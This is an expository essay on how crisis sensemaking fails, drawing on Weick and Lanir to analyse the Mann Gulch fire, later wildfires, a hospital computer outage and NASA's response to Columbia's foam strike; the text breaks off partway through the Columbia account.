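# When a Crisis Fits No Familiar Category: How Sensemaking Fails, and How New Kinds of Events Are Recognized

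## What is sensemaking, and what does its collapse mean?

Sensemaking is the work of finding out what is going on. People fit what they observe to an account of the situation, which then allows them to act. The term comes from research on organizations, much of which concerns crises, and the American psychologist Karl Weick did more than anyone to shape it. People in a crisis respond to what they think is happening, and when the situation is of a new kind, they often mistake it for a familiar one. Researchers have found this mistake in the response to a 1949 forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, that killed thirteen men, and in NASA's handling of a foam strike on the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

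*Sensemaking in Organizations* (Maitlis and Christianson, 2014), a review of the field, defines sensemaking as people's effort to understand events that are novel, ambiguous, confusing, or otherwise contrary to what they expect. By this definition, someone doing a familiar job in the familiar way begins sensemaking only when something does not fit their expectations.

### Naming comes before choosing

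Suppose a woman wakes at three in the morning to a beep. If it comes from a smoke alarm with a low battery, she changes the battery. If it comes from the carbon monoxide alarm, she leaves the house with her children. If it comes from a truck reversing in the street, she goes back to sleep. She will hardly weigh these options against one another, because once she has identified the beep, there is very little left to decide. If she identifies it wrongly, careful decision making will not save her, because she will be choosing among the wrong options.

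The beep is a cue, an observation that calls for interpretation. "Low battery" is a frame, the account or category she uses to interpret it. Holt and Cornelissen, in *Sensemaking Revisited*, follow Weick in describing interpretation as placing a cue in a frame, story or category learned earlier, which gives the cue its meaning. Her frame also affects what she notices next. With a low battery in mind, she looks for a new one and doesn't ask why she has a headache. If she does notice the headache, and concludes that the alarm is beeping because of carbon monoxide, she has reframed the cue.

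Theories of organization have mostly started from decisions, but Weick thought this skipped a step. In *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations*, Weick (1993) argued that an organization can be good at making decisions and still fail because its members have misunderstood what they are deciding about. He distinguished ignorant people, who have a clear question and can be helped by more information, from confused people, who don't know what question to ask. When people's old labels have stopped working, he wrote, "there is nothing to decide" until they have some sense of what is happening and who they are in it.

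The account people arrive at need not be true. *Organizing and the Process of Sensemaking* (Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld, 2005) includes this in its definition of sensemaking, in which people look back over what has happened so far and settle for a plausible account, one good enough to explain what they are doing and let them carry on. This is reasonable in daily life, where a beep in the night is usually a low battery and making certain every time would mean losing sleep. But an account seems plausible largely because it resembles earlier experience, so plausibility is a poor guide when earlier experience contains nothing similar.

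### People help to make the situation they interpret

Back in the hallway, the woman takes the alarm off the wall and pulls out its battery. The beeping stops, and she takes this as confirmation that the battery was low, although removing it would also have silenced a warning about carbon monoxide.

Weick calls this enactment, meaning that people's own actions help create the situation they then have to interpret. In *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations*, Weick (1988) divided the process into two steps. People first pick out part of a situation to attend to, guided by what they already expect. Then they act on that part, often changing it to be more like what they expected. His example is a control-room gauge that shows an unexpected rise in temperature. The operator might tap the gauge, call a supervisor, carry on with a tea break or walk out to look at the tank. Each response becomes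 enactment when it produces something that would not otherwise have been there, such as a supervisor on the way or another ten minutes of heating, which is then part of the situation the operator has to interpret.

Weick argued that people in a crisis often do not know which action is appropriate until they have tried one and seen what happens, and that what they try comes from their preconceptions. He was objecting to the operating manual of the Union Carbide plant at Bhopal, India, where a gas leak in 1984 killed thousands of people. The manual included an instruction to dump leaking gas into a spare tank, and a note that other situations might arise and "the situation will determine the appropriate action." Weick saw a delicate tradeoff between waiting for the situation to become clear, which may leave people confused, and acting in order to understand it, which may make things worse.

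Enactment also helps to explain why frames become fixed. When people act publicly, voluntarily and irreversibly, they need to justify what they did, and in time the justification becomes an unexamined assumption. Managers at Bhopal had committed themselves to secrecy about a dangerous production process, partly to avoid alarming people. Staff sounded the warning siren only when gas was already escaping, switched it off after five minutes, and did not restart it until ninety minutes into the leak. Weick attributed the long silence to a blind spot produced by the commitment to secrecy. He may be right, but he reasoned backward from the outcome, and disorder in the control room could also explain why the siren stayed off. Weick wrote that preconceptions are usually weak and actions usually novel, so expectations seldom trap people completely.

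Researchers broadly agree that people make sense of events by noticing cues, interpreting them and acting, and that these activities overlap because action produces new cues. Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld add that the process is social and retrospective, and that it involves people's sense of who they are. Researchers agree here on a description of sensemaking rather than on measured effects, and the description has gaps. Weick and colleagues wanted more attention to the future, to emotion and to how people persuade one another of an account. Maitlis and Christianson end their review with tensions the field has yet to resolve.

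Sandberg and Tsoukas (2014), in *Making sense of the sensemaking perspective*, find that only a handful of researchers have engaged critically with the approach. The weaknesses they identify in it include a preoccupation with disruptive episodes and the ambiguous status of enactment. The complaint about enactment has some merit, because the word can mean either that actions have consequences, which nobody would dispute, or that people construct the world they live in, which is hard to believe of a gas leak. In 1988, at least, Weick's position was close to the first meaning. He wrote that reactors, pipes and valves are real objects but that their significance remains open.

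### How new can an event be?

Novelty comes in degrees. A rare event of a known type, such as winning the lottery, is only mildly novel. The winner is amazed, but everyone who buys a ticket knows that someone wins.

An event can also be of a known type but an unknown scale. The Bhopal manual had an instruction for a leak but little guidance for a large one. An operator facing the large leak was right to call it a leak, but based their expectations of a leak on small ones. This degree of novelty is easy to underrate because the category is right and only the response is wrong.

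The most extreme case is an event for which people have no category at all. *Don't Design for Threats, Design for Surprise*, an article from the Naval Postgraduate School, extends the lottery example to such an event with a person who wins without having bought a ticket.

The article takes its two kinds of surprise from Zvi Lanir, an Israeli strategist who studied the Yom Kippur War of 1973, in which Egypt and Syria caught Israel unprepared. A situational surprise contradicts an expectation but leaves a person's general understanding intact, while a fundamental surprise shows that understanding to be wrong. *This Is an Every-Service Problem* (Cline, 2026) retells the anecdote Lanir used to explain the difference, a probably apocryphal story about the lexicographer Noah Webster. Webster comes home early and finds his wife in the arms of another man. "You surprised me," she exclaims. He corrects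 her: "No—you astonished me." Her surprise was situational, because she had only misjudged when he would return and a warning would have prevented it. His was fundamental, because he had been wrong about his marriage. Whether an event is new therefore depends on what the person experiencing it already believes.

*Fundamental On Situational Surprise* (Wears and Webb, 2011) lists four differences Lanir drew between fundamental and situational surprises. A fundamental surprise refutes basic beliefs about how things work. Nobody can specify beforehand what to watch for. Learning from it is hard, whereas learning from a situational surprise seems easy. Finally, advance information averts a situational surprise but brings about a fundamental one. If a friend had told Webster the truth that morning, the news would have astonished him as much as the sight did.

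Lanir's scheme divides surprises into situational and fundamental, but the difference may be one of degree. An event of known type and unknown scale could be either, depending on whether its size merely strains people's plans or breaks their beliefs about what such events can do. Sources disagree even about how to classify the 1973 war that prompted the distinction. According to Shapira, in *Early Warning Revisited*, Lanir held that Israel suffered a fundamental surprise, while an analysis from the National Institute for Public Policy (2025) describes the war as a situational surprise for Israeli intelligence. The classification depends largely on whose beliefs one examines and which of them one regards as basic.

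Wears and Webb's case shows how the two kinds can occur together. Shortly before midnight on a Monday, a network component failed and the computer systems of a large American teaching hospital crashed for 67 hours. The outage disrupted 52 major procedures, forced the hospital to divert at least 70 ambulance cases, and directly cost almost $4 million, though no patient is known to have been harmed. The hospital had had a total computer failure thirteen years earlier, so staff took this one for a rare event of a known type, and their response suited that kind of event. They adapted a command system rehearsed for hurricanes and sent idle billing staff around the building with orders and test results.

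But replacing the component did not bring the systems back. Some years earlier, during an abandoned project, someone had changed the permissions on the start-up files, and nobody in the computing department could now correct them. The staff had wrongly believed that they understood their own systems and that only sabotage could compromise access at that level. The full explanation took about 36 hours to emerge, and by then people had accepted that a broken part was to blame. The hospital's review produced 104 lessons, mostly local and technical. The more disturbing lesson, that past contractors might have made unknown changes anywhere in the system, stayed largely within the computing department.

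Wears and Webb call this a fundamental surprise error, in which people reinterpret a fundamental surprise as a situational one and repair the part that broke. Woods, Dekker and colleagues use the same name and give "human error" as a typical example, since an organization that blames an operator can avoid changing how it sees itself. Wears and Webb add that the hospital's hardware story was not false, since a component did fail and had to be replaced. The error is hard to see partly because the narrower account is true as far as it goes.

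Lanir also concluded that the better an organization becomes at preventing situational surprise, the more exposed it may be to fundamental surprise, because its instruments and routines detect deviations within a framework but cannot test the framework itself. Cline applies this conclusion to American military operations in space. The mechanism is plausible, but Cline supports it with historical examples and does not compare organizations that are better and worse at monitoring.

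### Keeping the wrong frame, and losing every frame

Weick used the collapse of sensemaking to mean something more drastic than a wrong diagnosis. In what he called a "cosmology episode," people suddenly feel that the world is no longer rational and orderly, and they also lose the means of restoring order. Bewildered people can often recover by asking a colleague, checking an instrument or waiting for instructions, but in a cosmology episode those resources are gone too. Weick described the feeling as "vu jàdé," the reverse of déjà vu: I have never been here, I do not know where I am, and I do not know who can help me.

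Weick thought that existing labels, such as fundamental surprise, emphasized how improbable an event was and explained too little about why people could not rebuild a sense of it. A fundamental surprise therefore need not lead to a cosmology episode. The hospital's computing staff, for example, were astonished but kept working. Weick had already written about cosmology episodes in 1985. When he applied the idea to the Mann Gulch fire eight years later, he wrote only that the men "may have felt" this way.

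Sensemaking can fail in two different ways. A group may keep a wrong frame and feel no confusion. Its members are calm and busy, and as far as they can tell, nothing needs explaining. NASA's managers during Columbia's last flight are the usual example. A group may also lose every frame. Its members then know that something is wrong but cannot say what, so they have no basis for choosing an action. They may freeze or fall back on whatever they have practiced most. People often confuse the two failures, probably because one can lead to the other. On Weick's account, the crew at Mann Gulch held on to a familiar frame for too long and then had none.

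The distinction matters because people who hold a wrong frame need a reason to doubt it, whereas people who have lost every frame already have enough doubt. A workable account, even a rough one, would help them act and see what happens. Weick made a related point in 1988, that the stubborn justifications that produce blind spots can also give people enough structure to get their bearings when they are confused.

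People can also make the opposite error and mistake a routine event for a new one. The woman in the hallway carries her children into the street because of a flat battery. A control-room crew drops a procedure that would have worked, because this time feels different. People who have turned out for several false alarms will be slower to turn out again, and any group that makes it easier to declare an event unprecedented should expect more of these errors. Weick warned that people lose their curiosity when they are overconfident, because they think they already know, and when they are overcautious, because they fear that looking further will only deepen their uncertainty.

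Nobody can tell from this literature how often people make the opposite error and raise the alarm over nothing. Sandberg and Tsoukas's complaint about disruptive episodes applies here, because researchers who choose their cases from disasters will find many people who missed something new and very few who raised a false alarm.

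## What happened at Mann Gulch, and does Weick's explanation hold?

Mann Gulch is a small valley that runs down to the Missouri River about twenty miles north of Helena, Montana. On the afternoon of 5 August 1949, fifteen smokejumpers (firefighters who parachute into places without roads) landed there to put out a lightning fire. Within two hours the fire had killed or fatally burned twelve of them and a local fire guard who had joined them. Weick made the disaster his main example of a group that loses both its organization and its understanding of the situation at the same time.

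### The afternoon of 5 August

The temperature in Helena reached 97 degrees that day, and the fire danger rating was 74 out of 100. The fire was first seen at 12:25 p.m., near the top of the ridge on the south side of the gulch. James Harrison, a guard from a nearby campground, fought it alone for about four hours until the jumpers arrived. They landed between 3:50 and 4:10. The air was so rough that the plane had to climb well above its normal height to drop the cargo, which scattered. The radio's parachute failed to open, and the radio smashed on the ground.

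The spotters on the plane had expected a "10:00 fire," meaning one the crew would control by ten the next morning. The men on the ground seem to have been equally relaxed. One survivor, Robert Sallee, told the official inquiry, "I took a look at the fire and decided it wasn't bad" (quoted in *Mann Gulch Fire*, Rothermel's 1993 reconstruction of the crew's last twenty minutes). Sallee thought the fire would continue up the ridge and burn little more that night.

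Gathering the gear took until nearly five o'clock. The foreman, Wagner Dodge, heard someone shouting near the fire, went to look, and met Harrison. His second in command, William Hellman, led the crew along the north side of the gulch toward the river. In a 1951 sworn statement quoted by the Associated Press (2019), Dodge said the plan was to get behind the fire. But the wind had shifted to the south that afternoon and strengthened, and the shape of the land turned it up the gulch, so the crew was walking straight into it. A ranger at the river end estimated the wind at 20 to 30 miles an hour, with gusts to 40.

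Dodge and Harrison caught up at about 5:40. Five minutes and some 400 yards later, the men found fire between them and the river. Burning fragments had blown down from the ridge and started new fires in the timber ahead, on their own side of the gulch. Dodge turned the crew around when the flames were 150 to 200 yards away, and led them back up the gulch at an angle across the slope.

After 450 yards, at about 5:53, Dodge told the men to drop their heavy tools. The fire was then 75 to 100 yards behind them. Two minutes and 240 yards later they came out of the trees into dry grass, where Dodge stopped and lit the grass in front of him with a match. His fire burned quickly up the slope and left a patch of ground with no fuel on it. The main fire was about 50 yards away when he called the men into the patch. Somebody said, "To hell with that, I'm getting out of here!" and nobody joined him.

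Dodge lay face down in the ashes while the main fire went past. He said later that the wind lifted him off the ground three times. Sallee and another jumper, Walter Rumsey, climbed straight up the slope beside the escape fire, got through a crevice in the rock wall at the top, and sheltered in a rockslide. Hellman also got over the ridge but died of his burns the next day. Another jumper, Joseph Sylvia, lived only a short while. Harrison's watch stopped at 5:56, eleven minutes after the crew turned around.

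The clock times are less certain than the order of events. Weick reports that another watch from the site read 5:42, and that in 1951 a member of the inquiry persuaded both surviving jumpers and the district ranger to change their testimony about timing, for reasons nobody has explained. If the men died before 5:56, the whole sequence may have happened earlier, or they may have had less time than in the official account.

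### How sense and structure came apart

Weick wanted to know why a crew in plain danger refused the one measure that would have saved it. His answer begins with the crew's expectation of a 10:00 fire. He argued that the men kept using this expectation to explain what they saw, so less and less of it made sense. The flames across the gulch looked fierce, but the jumper David Navon was taking photographs of them. Dodge, the foreman, was worried enough to move the crew, yet he and Harrison had stopped to eat. Then Dodge, the only one who saw the fire cross the gulch, turned everyone away from the river, where they had expected to be safe.

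Meanwhile the crew was losing its simple structure. Dodge, the foreman, chose the route and gave the orders. Hellman, his second, walked at the back, repeated the orders and checked that the men understood them. When Dodge went to find Harrison, Hellman moved to the front, a job he was less used to, and left nobody at the back. The line stretched out, and Navon tried to lead it. Most of the men hardly knew one another, because the smokejumpers put together a different crew for each fire.

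According to Weick, each of these losses made the other worse. People who share an understanding of a situation can divide up the work, and people who keep doing their part show one another what is going on. A man who no longer knows who is giving the orders has more trouble understanding them, and when he can't understand an order, he has less reason to regard anyone as his leader.

In Weick's account, the order to drop tools matters because it signaled that the fire had beaten the men and took away what marked them as firefighters. Weick imagines each man wondering who he was if he was no longer a firefighter. By the time Dodge lit his fire, he in effect had no crew left to command, and the men saw someone setting fire to their only way out. Weick calls this a cosmology episode, in which people lose both their sense of what is happening and the means to rebuild it.

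Weick also uses it to explain panic. He follows Freud, who thought that a group breaks up first and that its members then panic because they face the danger alone. People usually suppose the reverse, that fear breaks up the group. Weick finds support for Freud's view in the survivors. Sallee and Rumsey stayed together, and when Rumsey collapsed into a juniper bush just beyond the crevice, Sallee stood over him without a word until he got up. Dodge still believed that he had a crew to look after.

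### Did the men keep their tools?

"Drop your tools" has become a lesson about people who cling to familiar equipment or ideas when they would do better without them. Weick later suggested ten reasons for this reluctance. Some are practical, such as not hearing the order or never having practiced dropping anything. Others have more to do with pride, since throwing away a tool can feel like admitting failure.

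Mann Gulch is a poor example of firefighters refusing to drop their tools. Rothermel notes that, according to the official report, all the tools lay within a circle 100 feet across, so the men dropped them more or less where Dodge told them to. Carrying the tools for the previous eight minutes must have slowed the men down, but they did so because the order came late. In his 1993 article, Weick himself says that the men threw their tools away, and he treats this as part of what destroyed the crew.

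It is hard to give crews practical advice about their tools, because telling them to drop the tools is dangerous if tools hold a crew together, and telling them to keep the tools is dangerous if tools slow people down. The blog post *hang on to your tools* (2009) points to this tension between what Weick concluded from Mann Gulch and what the investigator Ted Putnam concluded from a later fire at South Canyon, Colorado. The two conclusions are compatible if crews practice dropping their tools beforehand, so that they see the order as an ordinary part of the job and no longer take it to mean that the job is over. This practice seems sensible whatever one thinks about identity.

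### Four things that might have helped

Weick proposed four sources of resilience, by which he meant things that keep a group working after its ordinary arrangements fail.

Improvisation is making something useful from whatever is at hand. As far as anyone knows, Dodge had no training in escape fires. Prairie settlers had used them, and one appears in a novel of 1827, but Dodge had worked mostly in forests, where the method fails because timber burns too slowly. He knew that a fire needs fuel, and he probably also knew the Forest Service's four guidelines for emergencies: to start a backfire, to get to a ridge top where fuel is thin, to turn into the fire and work through it, and not to let the fire choose where it hits you. Weick observes that the escape fire more or less fits all four. Men with more practice at improvising might have seen what the burned patch was for, or thought of something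 else.

In what Weick calls a virtual role system, each member keeps the whole crew's roles in mind and can take over any of them. If the crew had worked this way, someone else would have dropped back to repeat the orders when Hellman moved to the front of the line. At the escape fire, a jumper who could put himself in the foreman's place might have asked why an experienced man would light the grass just there.

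Weick uses "wisdom" to mean an attitude toward one's own knowledge that avoids both overconfidence and too much caution. Smokejumpers' job was to put out fires while they were small, so they had seen many small fires and learned little about large ones. A crew that was wise in this sense would have treated "10:00 fire" as a guess. The strong wind in their faces might then have worried them before 5:45, since it would drive any fire below them up the gulch.

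Respectful interaction, the last of the four, comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell. It means that people trust what others report, report honestly themselves, and take their own perceptions seriously. A man who thought the flames looked bad could have said so even though Navon was taking photographs, and Dodge could have told the crew why he was turning them around. Weick compares Dodge with good airline captains, who brief a new crew before takeoff and tell them to speak up about mistakes, and he concludes that Dodge had not built his team in advance.

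These suggestions are reasonable, but Weick derived them from this disaster, so the fact that they fit it isn't evidence that they work. They could also conflict. Trust alone might have brought the men into the ashes, because they only needed to do as Dodge asked, while a crew keen to improvise might have scattered even sooner.

### What Weick could know

Weick reanalyzed Norman Maclean's *Young Men and Fire* (1992) and did no fieldwork at Mann Gulch himself. Maclean, a retired professor and former firefighter, spent years on the case. He was careful, but he started collecting documents in 1976, more than twenty years after Dodge died. He took Sallee and Rumsey back to the gulch in 1978. When he compared their memories with objects still on the ground, he found that they remembered events after they reached safety more accurately than those in the minutes before, on which Weick's argument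 mainly depends.

The claim that the crew thought the fire was routine is nonetheless well supported by Sallee's statement and by physical evidence. In the transcript of the US Forest Service's *Board of Review of Mann Gulch Fire* (1949), the head of fire control tells the board that it will see things piled in the normal way at the landing place, which indicated that the men were not worried. The regional forester conceded that nobody in the Forest Service had predicted what the fire did.

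Weick goes further and calls the belief stubborn, but he has much less evidence for this. His source for the 10:00 fire is what the spotters on the plane thought. When the crew found fire in its way, it turned back, and Sallee and Rumsey recognized the danger and moved up close to Dodge. A belief that people give up within minutes of the first clear evidence against it is hardly stubborn. Weick could reply that there had been earlier evidence and that the men should have doubted sooner.

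Weick's claim that by the end the men had no explanation at all for what was happening is weaker still. Nearly all the men who could have described their thinking at that point died. One recollection from the survivors also counts against the claim. Rothermel reports that Sallee and Rumsey thought Dodge had lit his fire to shield them from the main one. They were wrong about his plan, but they did have an explanation for it, and they climbed the side of the escape fire that kept it between them and the main fire. Hellman climbed the other side, and the flames caught him.

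The refusal also has a simpler explanation. Nobody had taught these men about escape fires, and running for the ridge was one of the four official guidelines. According to the news site Wildfire Today, Dodge told investigators that he had asked the men nearby to wait for the middle of the burned area to cool and then take refuge in it with him. He was asking them to stand still beside one fire while another was half a minute away. That would have taken great trust, and I don't think a collapse of meaning is needed to explain why they ran.

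### Could anyone have won the race?

In *Mann Gulch Fire: A Race That Couldn't Be Won*, Richard Rothermel, a fire scientist at the Forest Service's laboratory in Missoula, reconstructed how the fire spread. He estimated the wind, slope and fuel along the crew's route, calculated how fast a fire would spread under those conditions, and fitted the results to the testimony, the places where the bodies lay and the time on Harrison's watch.

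| Part of the route | Distance | Crew's speed (feet per minute) | Fire's speed (feet per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the turn to the dropping of tools | 450 yards | 170 | 170 to 280 |
| From there to the escape fire | 240 yards | 360 | 360 to 610 |
| Beyond the escape fire, for the slowest men | 100 yards | about 400 | 600 to 750 |

The men went faster on each successive part of the route, but the fire gained speed more quickly than they did. Grass burns faster than timber, and as the trees thinned out, more wind reached the flames. The crew was retreating up the gulch into ground where the fire would travel faster. Rothermel warns that these figures are estimates, however precise they look.

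Rothermel's calculations also suggest that four of the men never refused Dodge's order to enter the escape fire. Their bodies lay 375 yards beyond it. To get that far after stopping with Dodge, they would have had to run uphill at about six and a half miles an hour, over loose rock and in thick smoke. Rothermel thinks they had probably gone ahead before Dodge lit the fire. If so, Weick is wrong to write that fifteen people rejected the order.

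Weick knew how fast the fire moved. Wildfire Today reports that Maclean had already used Rothermel's diagram of the race between the fire and the crew in his book, and Weick quotes one of the figures. But Weick treated the race as background and never asked how much of the outcome it explained by itself.

Rothermel's account of the race explains a good deal, but not everything. Once the men had dropped their tools, few of them could have outrun the fire. But they had spent the previous eight minutes covering 450 yards, which would have taken less than four minutes at the speed they managed afterward. The rock wall was only 100 to 140 yards above them at the escape fire, so the extra time might have let more of them reach the ridge. Running earlier might also have exhausted them, since one man had already collapsed before that point. Rothermel suspects they did not run at once because they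 had not yet realized how serious their situation was. His account therefore includes a failure of sensemaking, and it comes earlier than the one Weick emphasizes.

The men also didn't have to outrun the fire to survive. A later analysis, summarized by Wildfire Today, puts the area burned by the escape fire at about 120 by 86 feet when the main fire reached it. That was enough room for sixteen people to lie down, though they might not all have been able to get through the burning edge safely.

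### What would separate the two explanations

The speed of the fire did not alone determine who survived; the men's choices mattered even in the last minute. They set out from the escape fire at the same time but met different fates. Dodge survived by lying down there, and Sallee and Rumsey survived by climbing. The men who continued along the slope died.

The claim that the crew's organization mattered is harder to support. A third jumper climbed with Sallee and Rumsey as far as the rock wall, but did not go through the crevice and died a few hundred feet away. Weick credits Sallee and Rumsey's survival to their partnership, but finding the crevice despite the smoke, and fitting through it, may have been just as important.

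Comparing Mann Gulch with the Butte fire in Idaho can't show how much discipline contributed to survival, because too many other things differed between the two fires. The Butte fire trapped 73 firefighters in August 1985, and all of them survived, although it was more intense than the fire at Mann Gulch. They were the sort of crew Weick recommends, and they stayed together, followed orders and kept in touch by radio. But they also had reflective shelters to lie under and cleared safety zones larger than football fields, and Rothermel says they could not have survived without the zones.

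A comparison of many crews entrapped by fires of similar speed, including crews in which everyone survived, would be better evidence than a single disaster. Simulations could also help if researchers gave the same confusing sequence of cues to crews of strangers and to established crews, with and without a briefing, and counted how many people followed a foreman into an unfamiliar refuge. Neither Weick nor Rothermel attempted either kind of study.

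### South Canyon and Yarnell Hill

On 6 July 1994, a year after Weick's article appeared, the South Canyon fire killed fourteen firefighters on Storm King Mountain in Colorado. Investigators at the time believed that 23 wildland firefighters who had died since 1990 might have survived if they had dropped their equipment and run faster. This supports the lesson about tools much better than anything at Mann Gulch does.

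A paper in the US Forest Service's *Findings From the Wildland Firefighters Human Factors Workshop* found that the human and organizational failures at South Canyon resembled those that Weick "hypothesizes" for Mann Gulch, which is a fair word for his explanation. Weick's *South Canyon Revisited* returns to briefings, leadership, tools and wisdom from his earlier analysis, and extends the inquiry to dispatchers and top management so that nobody would blame the deaths on the errors of the people on the hill. The resemblance between the two fires is suggestive, but readers who already have Weick's categories in mind will tend to find them. Another study of South Canyon, *A "worldview" of disaster* (2003), similarly warns that people who reconstruct a disaster may see the organization differently from those who were in it.

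The fire at Yarnell Hill, Arizona, is harder to explain with Weick's account. On 30 June 2013 it killed nineteen members of the Granite Mountain Hotshots, a crew that trained and worked together through whole fire seasons. They had left the safety of burned ground and were walking to a ranch they also considered safe. A ridge hid the approaching fire. They were about a quarter of a mile from the ranch when the fire reached them.

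In *The collapse of sensemaking at Yarnell Hill*, Parrish, Clark and Holloway (2020) compare the Yarnell Hill fire with Mann Gulch. Both fires changed quickly and unpredictably, but Mann Gulch involved one small crew, while Yarnell Hill involved hundreds of people, with aircraft overhead and crowded radio channels. The Yarnell Hill fire also generated some of its own weather. Parrish and colleagues propose that such conditions create "trigger traps," in which each new change makes people restart sensemaking before they have worked out what the last one meant.

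The evidence from that afternoon fits the idea rather badly, though it is plausible for a fire that alters its own wind. At 2:02 p.m. forecasters warned of possible thunderstorms with winds of 35 to 45 miles an hour, which did not arrive. At 3:26 they warned of winds of 40 to 50. The wind shifted at about 3:50, but the main gusts didn't reach the south end of the fire until 4:30. The official investigators, whom Parrish and colleagues quote, thought that the crew might have mistaken the earlier shift for the one in the forecast. If so, the men had wrongly concluded that the worst of the wind had come, rather than getting stuck at the beginning of sensemaking. The study used only published accounts, without interviews, so it can't settle what they believed.

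It is more convincing about enactment, the way people's actions help create the situation they face. The crew said little on the radio, possibly to avoid burdening a busy command post. The commanders knew the men had been on burned ground and assumed they were still there. In the half hour before the deaths, the commanders had almost no direct information about the crew. An air tanker with 11,400 gallons of retardant was circling nearby, but those aboard did not know where the men were or whether they needed help.

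Nothing in this account suggests that the hotshots had lost their roles or their trust in one another. As far as anyone can tell, the crew was well organized but had a mistaken picture of the fire, and communication broke down between them and the rest of the operation. Parrish and colleagues suggest using GPS to send every firefighter's position automatically to the command post. At Yarnell Hill, this would have shown the commanders that the crew had left the burned ground, even if no one on the hill had realized that something was wrong.

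## Why did NASA treat Columbia's foam strike as routine?

NASA had sixteen days to understand what had happened to the space shuttle Columbia, far longer than the minutes the smokejumpers had at Mann Gulch. On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam came off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the front edge of the left wing. Engineers saw the strike on film the next morning, and many of them worried about it for days. The mission's managers decided that any damage could be repaired after landing. When Columbia re-entered the atmosphere on 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged edge and melted the aluminum inside. The shuttle broke up sixteen minutes before its scheduled touchdown, killing all seven astronauts.

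Foam had been falling off shuttles for more than twenty years, so managers already had a correct name for the event and records of earlier cases. But this piece was unusually large, and it hit a part of the wing that engineers had tested against ice rather than foam.

### How falling foam became a maintenance matter

The tank held liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen. Without the foam, ice would have formed on the outside and broken off at launch. Workers shaped the thickest pieces by hand to cover fittings such as the bipod, which joined the tank to the orbiter (the winged part of the shuttle). The piece that struck Columbia came from the foam ramp over the left side of the bipod.

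The shuttle's designers thought falling foam was dangerous. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original requirements forbade the tank to shed debris during the climb, so the orbiter's heat protection had to withstand only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a penny dropped one foot. Columbia's first flight, in 1981, violated this requirement. Technicians had to replace more than 300 tiles, and engineers said they would have had trouble clearing the launch if they had known how much debris to expect.

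Under NASA's procedures, once staff logged something as an in-flight anomaly, somebody had to resolve it or prove it harmless before the next launch. Staff logged the first known loss of bipod foam, in 1983, as an anomaly and closed it after technicians repaired the tiles. The paperwork for the next flight did not mention correcting the foam. After another large loss in 1992, two NASA offices closed the matter on different grounds. One called the damage an accepted risk, meaning a real threat that NASA had chosen to tolerate, while the other said it was not a flight or safety issue. In later years, managers tended to blur the distinction between these categories.

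By 1993 NASA personnel were describing foam debris as "in-family," the agency's label for a problem it had already experienced, analyzed and understood. An "out-of-family" problem was one outside the expected range or one that had not occurred before. Foam loss met only the first part of the in-family definition. NASA had experienced it many times but did not know why the foam came off, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found no thorough analysis of the hazard.

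In 1997 Columbia returned from one flight with 109 pits more than an inch across, and staff classed the damage as out-of-family. Over the next nine flights engineers sanded and vented the foam until managers judged the shedding acceptable, although the work had only brought it back to its earlier level. By then people were comparing each foam loss with previous losses instead of with the requirement that there be none. They called the damage a "turnaround" issue, meaning work for the maintenance crews between flights.

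The left bipod ramp is known to have lost foam on seven flights, including Columbia's last.

| Flight | Date | Foam missing from the left ramp | What NASA did at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STS-7 | June 1983 | 19 by 12 inches | Logged an anomaly, closed it after tile repairs |
| STS-32R | January 1990 | Part of a hole up to 28 inches wide | Logged an anomaly, drilled vent holes |
| STS-50 | June 1992 | About 26 by 10 inches | Logged two anomalies, closed them on conflicting grounds |
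| STS-52 | October 1992 | 8 by 4 inches | Did not notice |
| STS-62 | March 1994 | 1 by 3 inches | Did not notice |
| STS-112 | October 2002 | 4 by 5 by 12 inches | Assigned an "action" |
| STS-107 | January 2003 | Roughly 20 inches long | Called it a turnaround issue |

### The decision after STS-112

Delays had pushed Columbia's last mission, STS-107, behind STS-112 and STS-113. On STS-112, bipod foam from the tank missed the orbiter and gouged the insulation at the base of a booster rocket. The Intercenter Photo Working Group, the engineers who studied launch film, recommended logging an anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew about. A committee chaired by the shuttle program manager, Ron Dittemore, decided against it and instead assigned an "action" telling the office responsible for the tank to find the cause and propose a remedy. The answer was due on 5 December,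 after STS-113's planned launch on 10 November, and the deadline later slipped until after Columbia's flight.

The choice of word mattered because NASA would have had to resolve an anomaly before the next launch, but not an action. If resolving one had delayed STS-113 beyond early December, the crew on the International Space Station would have exceeded its 180-day limit in orbit. NASA would also have missed the 19 February 2004 launch date it had promised for Node 2, a station module.

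At the readiness review for STS-113, the tank's project manager argued that foam had never caused dangerous damage in more than a hundred flights, that the ramp's design had not changed, and that experienced people had applied the foam. The design had in fact changed. NASA's safety office added an estimate that the foam had a 99 percent chance of staying on. It reached this figure by leaving out the losses of 1983, 1990 and 1992 and counting the right-hand ramp, which has never been seen to shed foam. The Board later found seven losses from the left ramp on the 72 flights with usable pictures, or about one flight in ten.

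Officials at the review objected to the claim that foam had never been a safety issue. They insisted on calling it an "accepted risk" instead, then cleared the flight. The documents for Columbia's own readiness review do not discuss the foam loss on STS-112, because it had been classified as an "action" and the rules did not require anyone to discuss actions.

### January 2003, day by day

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight* is the fullest record of the flight and reprints logs, e-mails and meeting transcripts. On Friday, 17 January, the second day of the flight, the photo group found the strike on film, but no camera had a clear view of the impact. The engineers had never seen such a large piece of foam hit so late in the climb. Their chair, Bob Page, made the first of three requests for images when he asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, to obtain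 pictures of the wing in orbit, which meant asking the military.

The same day, an engineering manager at the contractor United Space Alliance reported that the strike was out-of-family. That afternoon, before anyone had analyzed the strike, senior managers at NASA and the contractor said nobody needed to work on it over the holiday weekend. One of their reasons was the toughness of reinforced carbon-carbon (RCC), the material in the panels along the wing's front edge.

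Boeing engineers worked through the weekend anyway. They estimated that the foam had struck at about 511 miles an hour and measured either 20 by 20 by 2 inches or 20 by 16 by 6 inches. They used a computer model called Crater to predict the damage to the tiles. Engineers had calibrated Crater on pieces of about three cubic inches, and the larger estimate for Columbia's foam was 640 times that size. The analyst had used the program only twice before and had reservations about using it here. He did not consult the more experienced colleagues in California who had handled Crater on every earlier mission.

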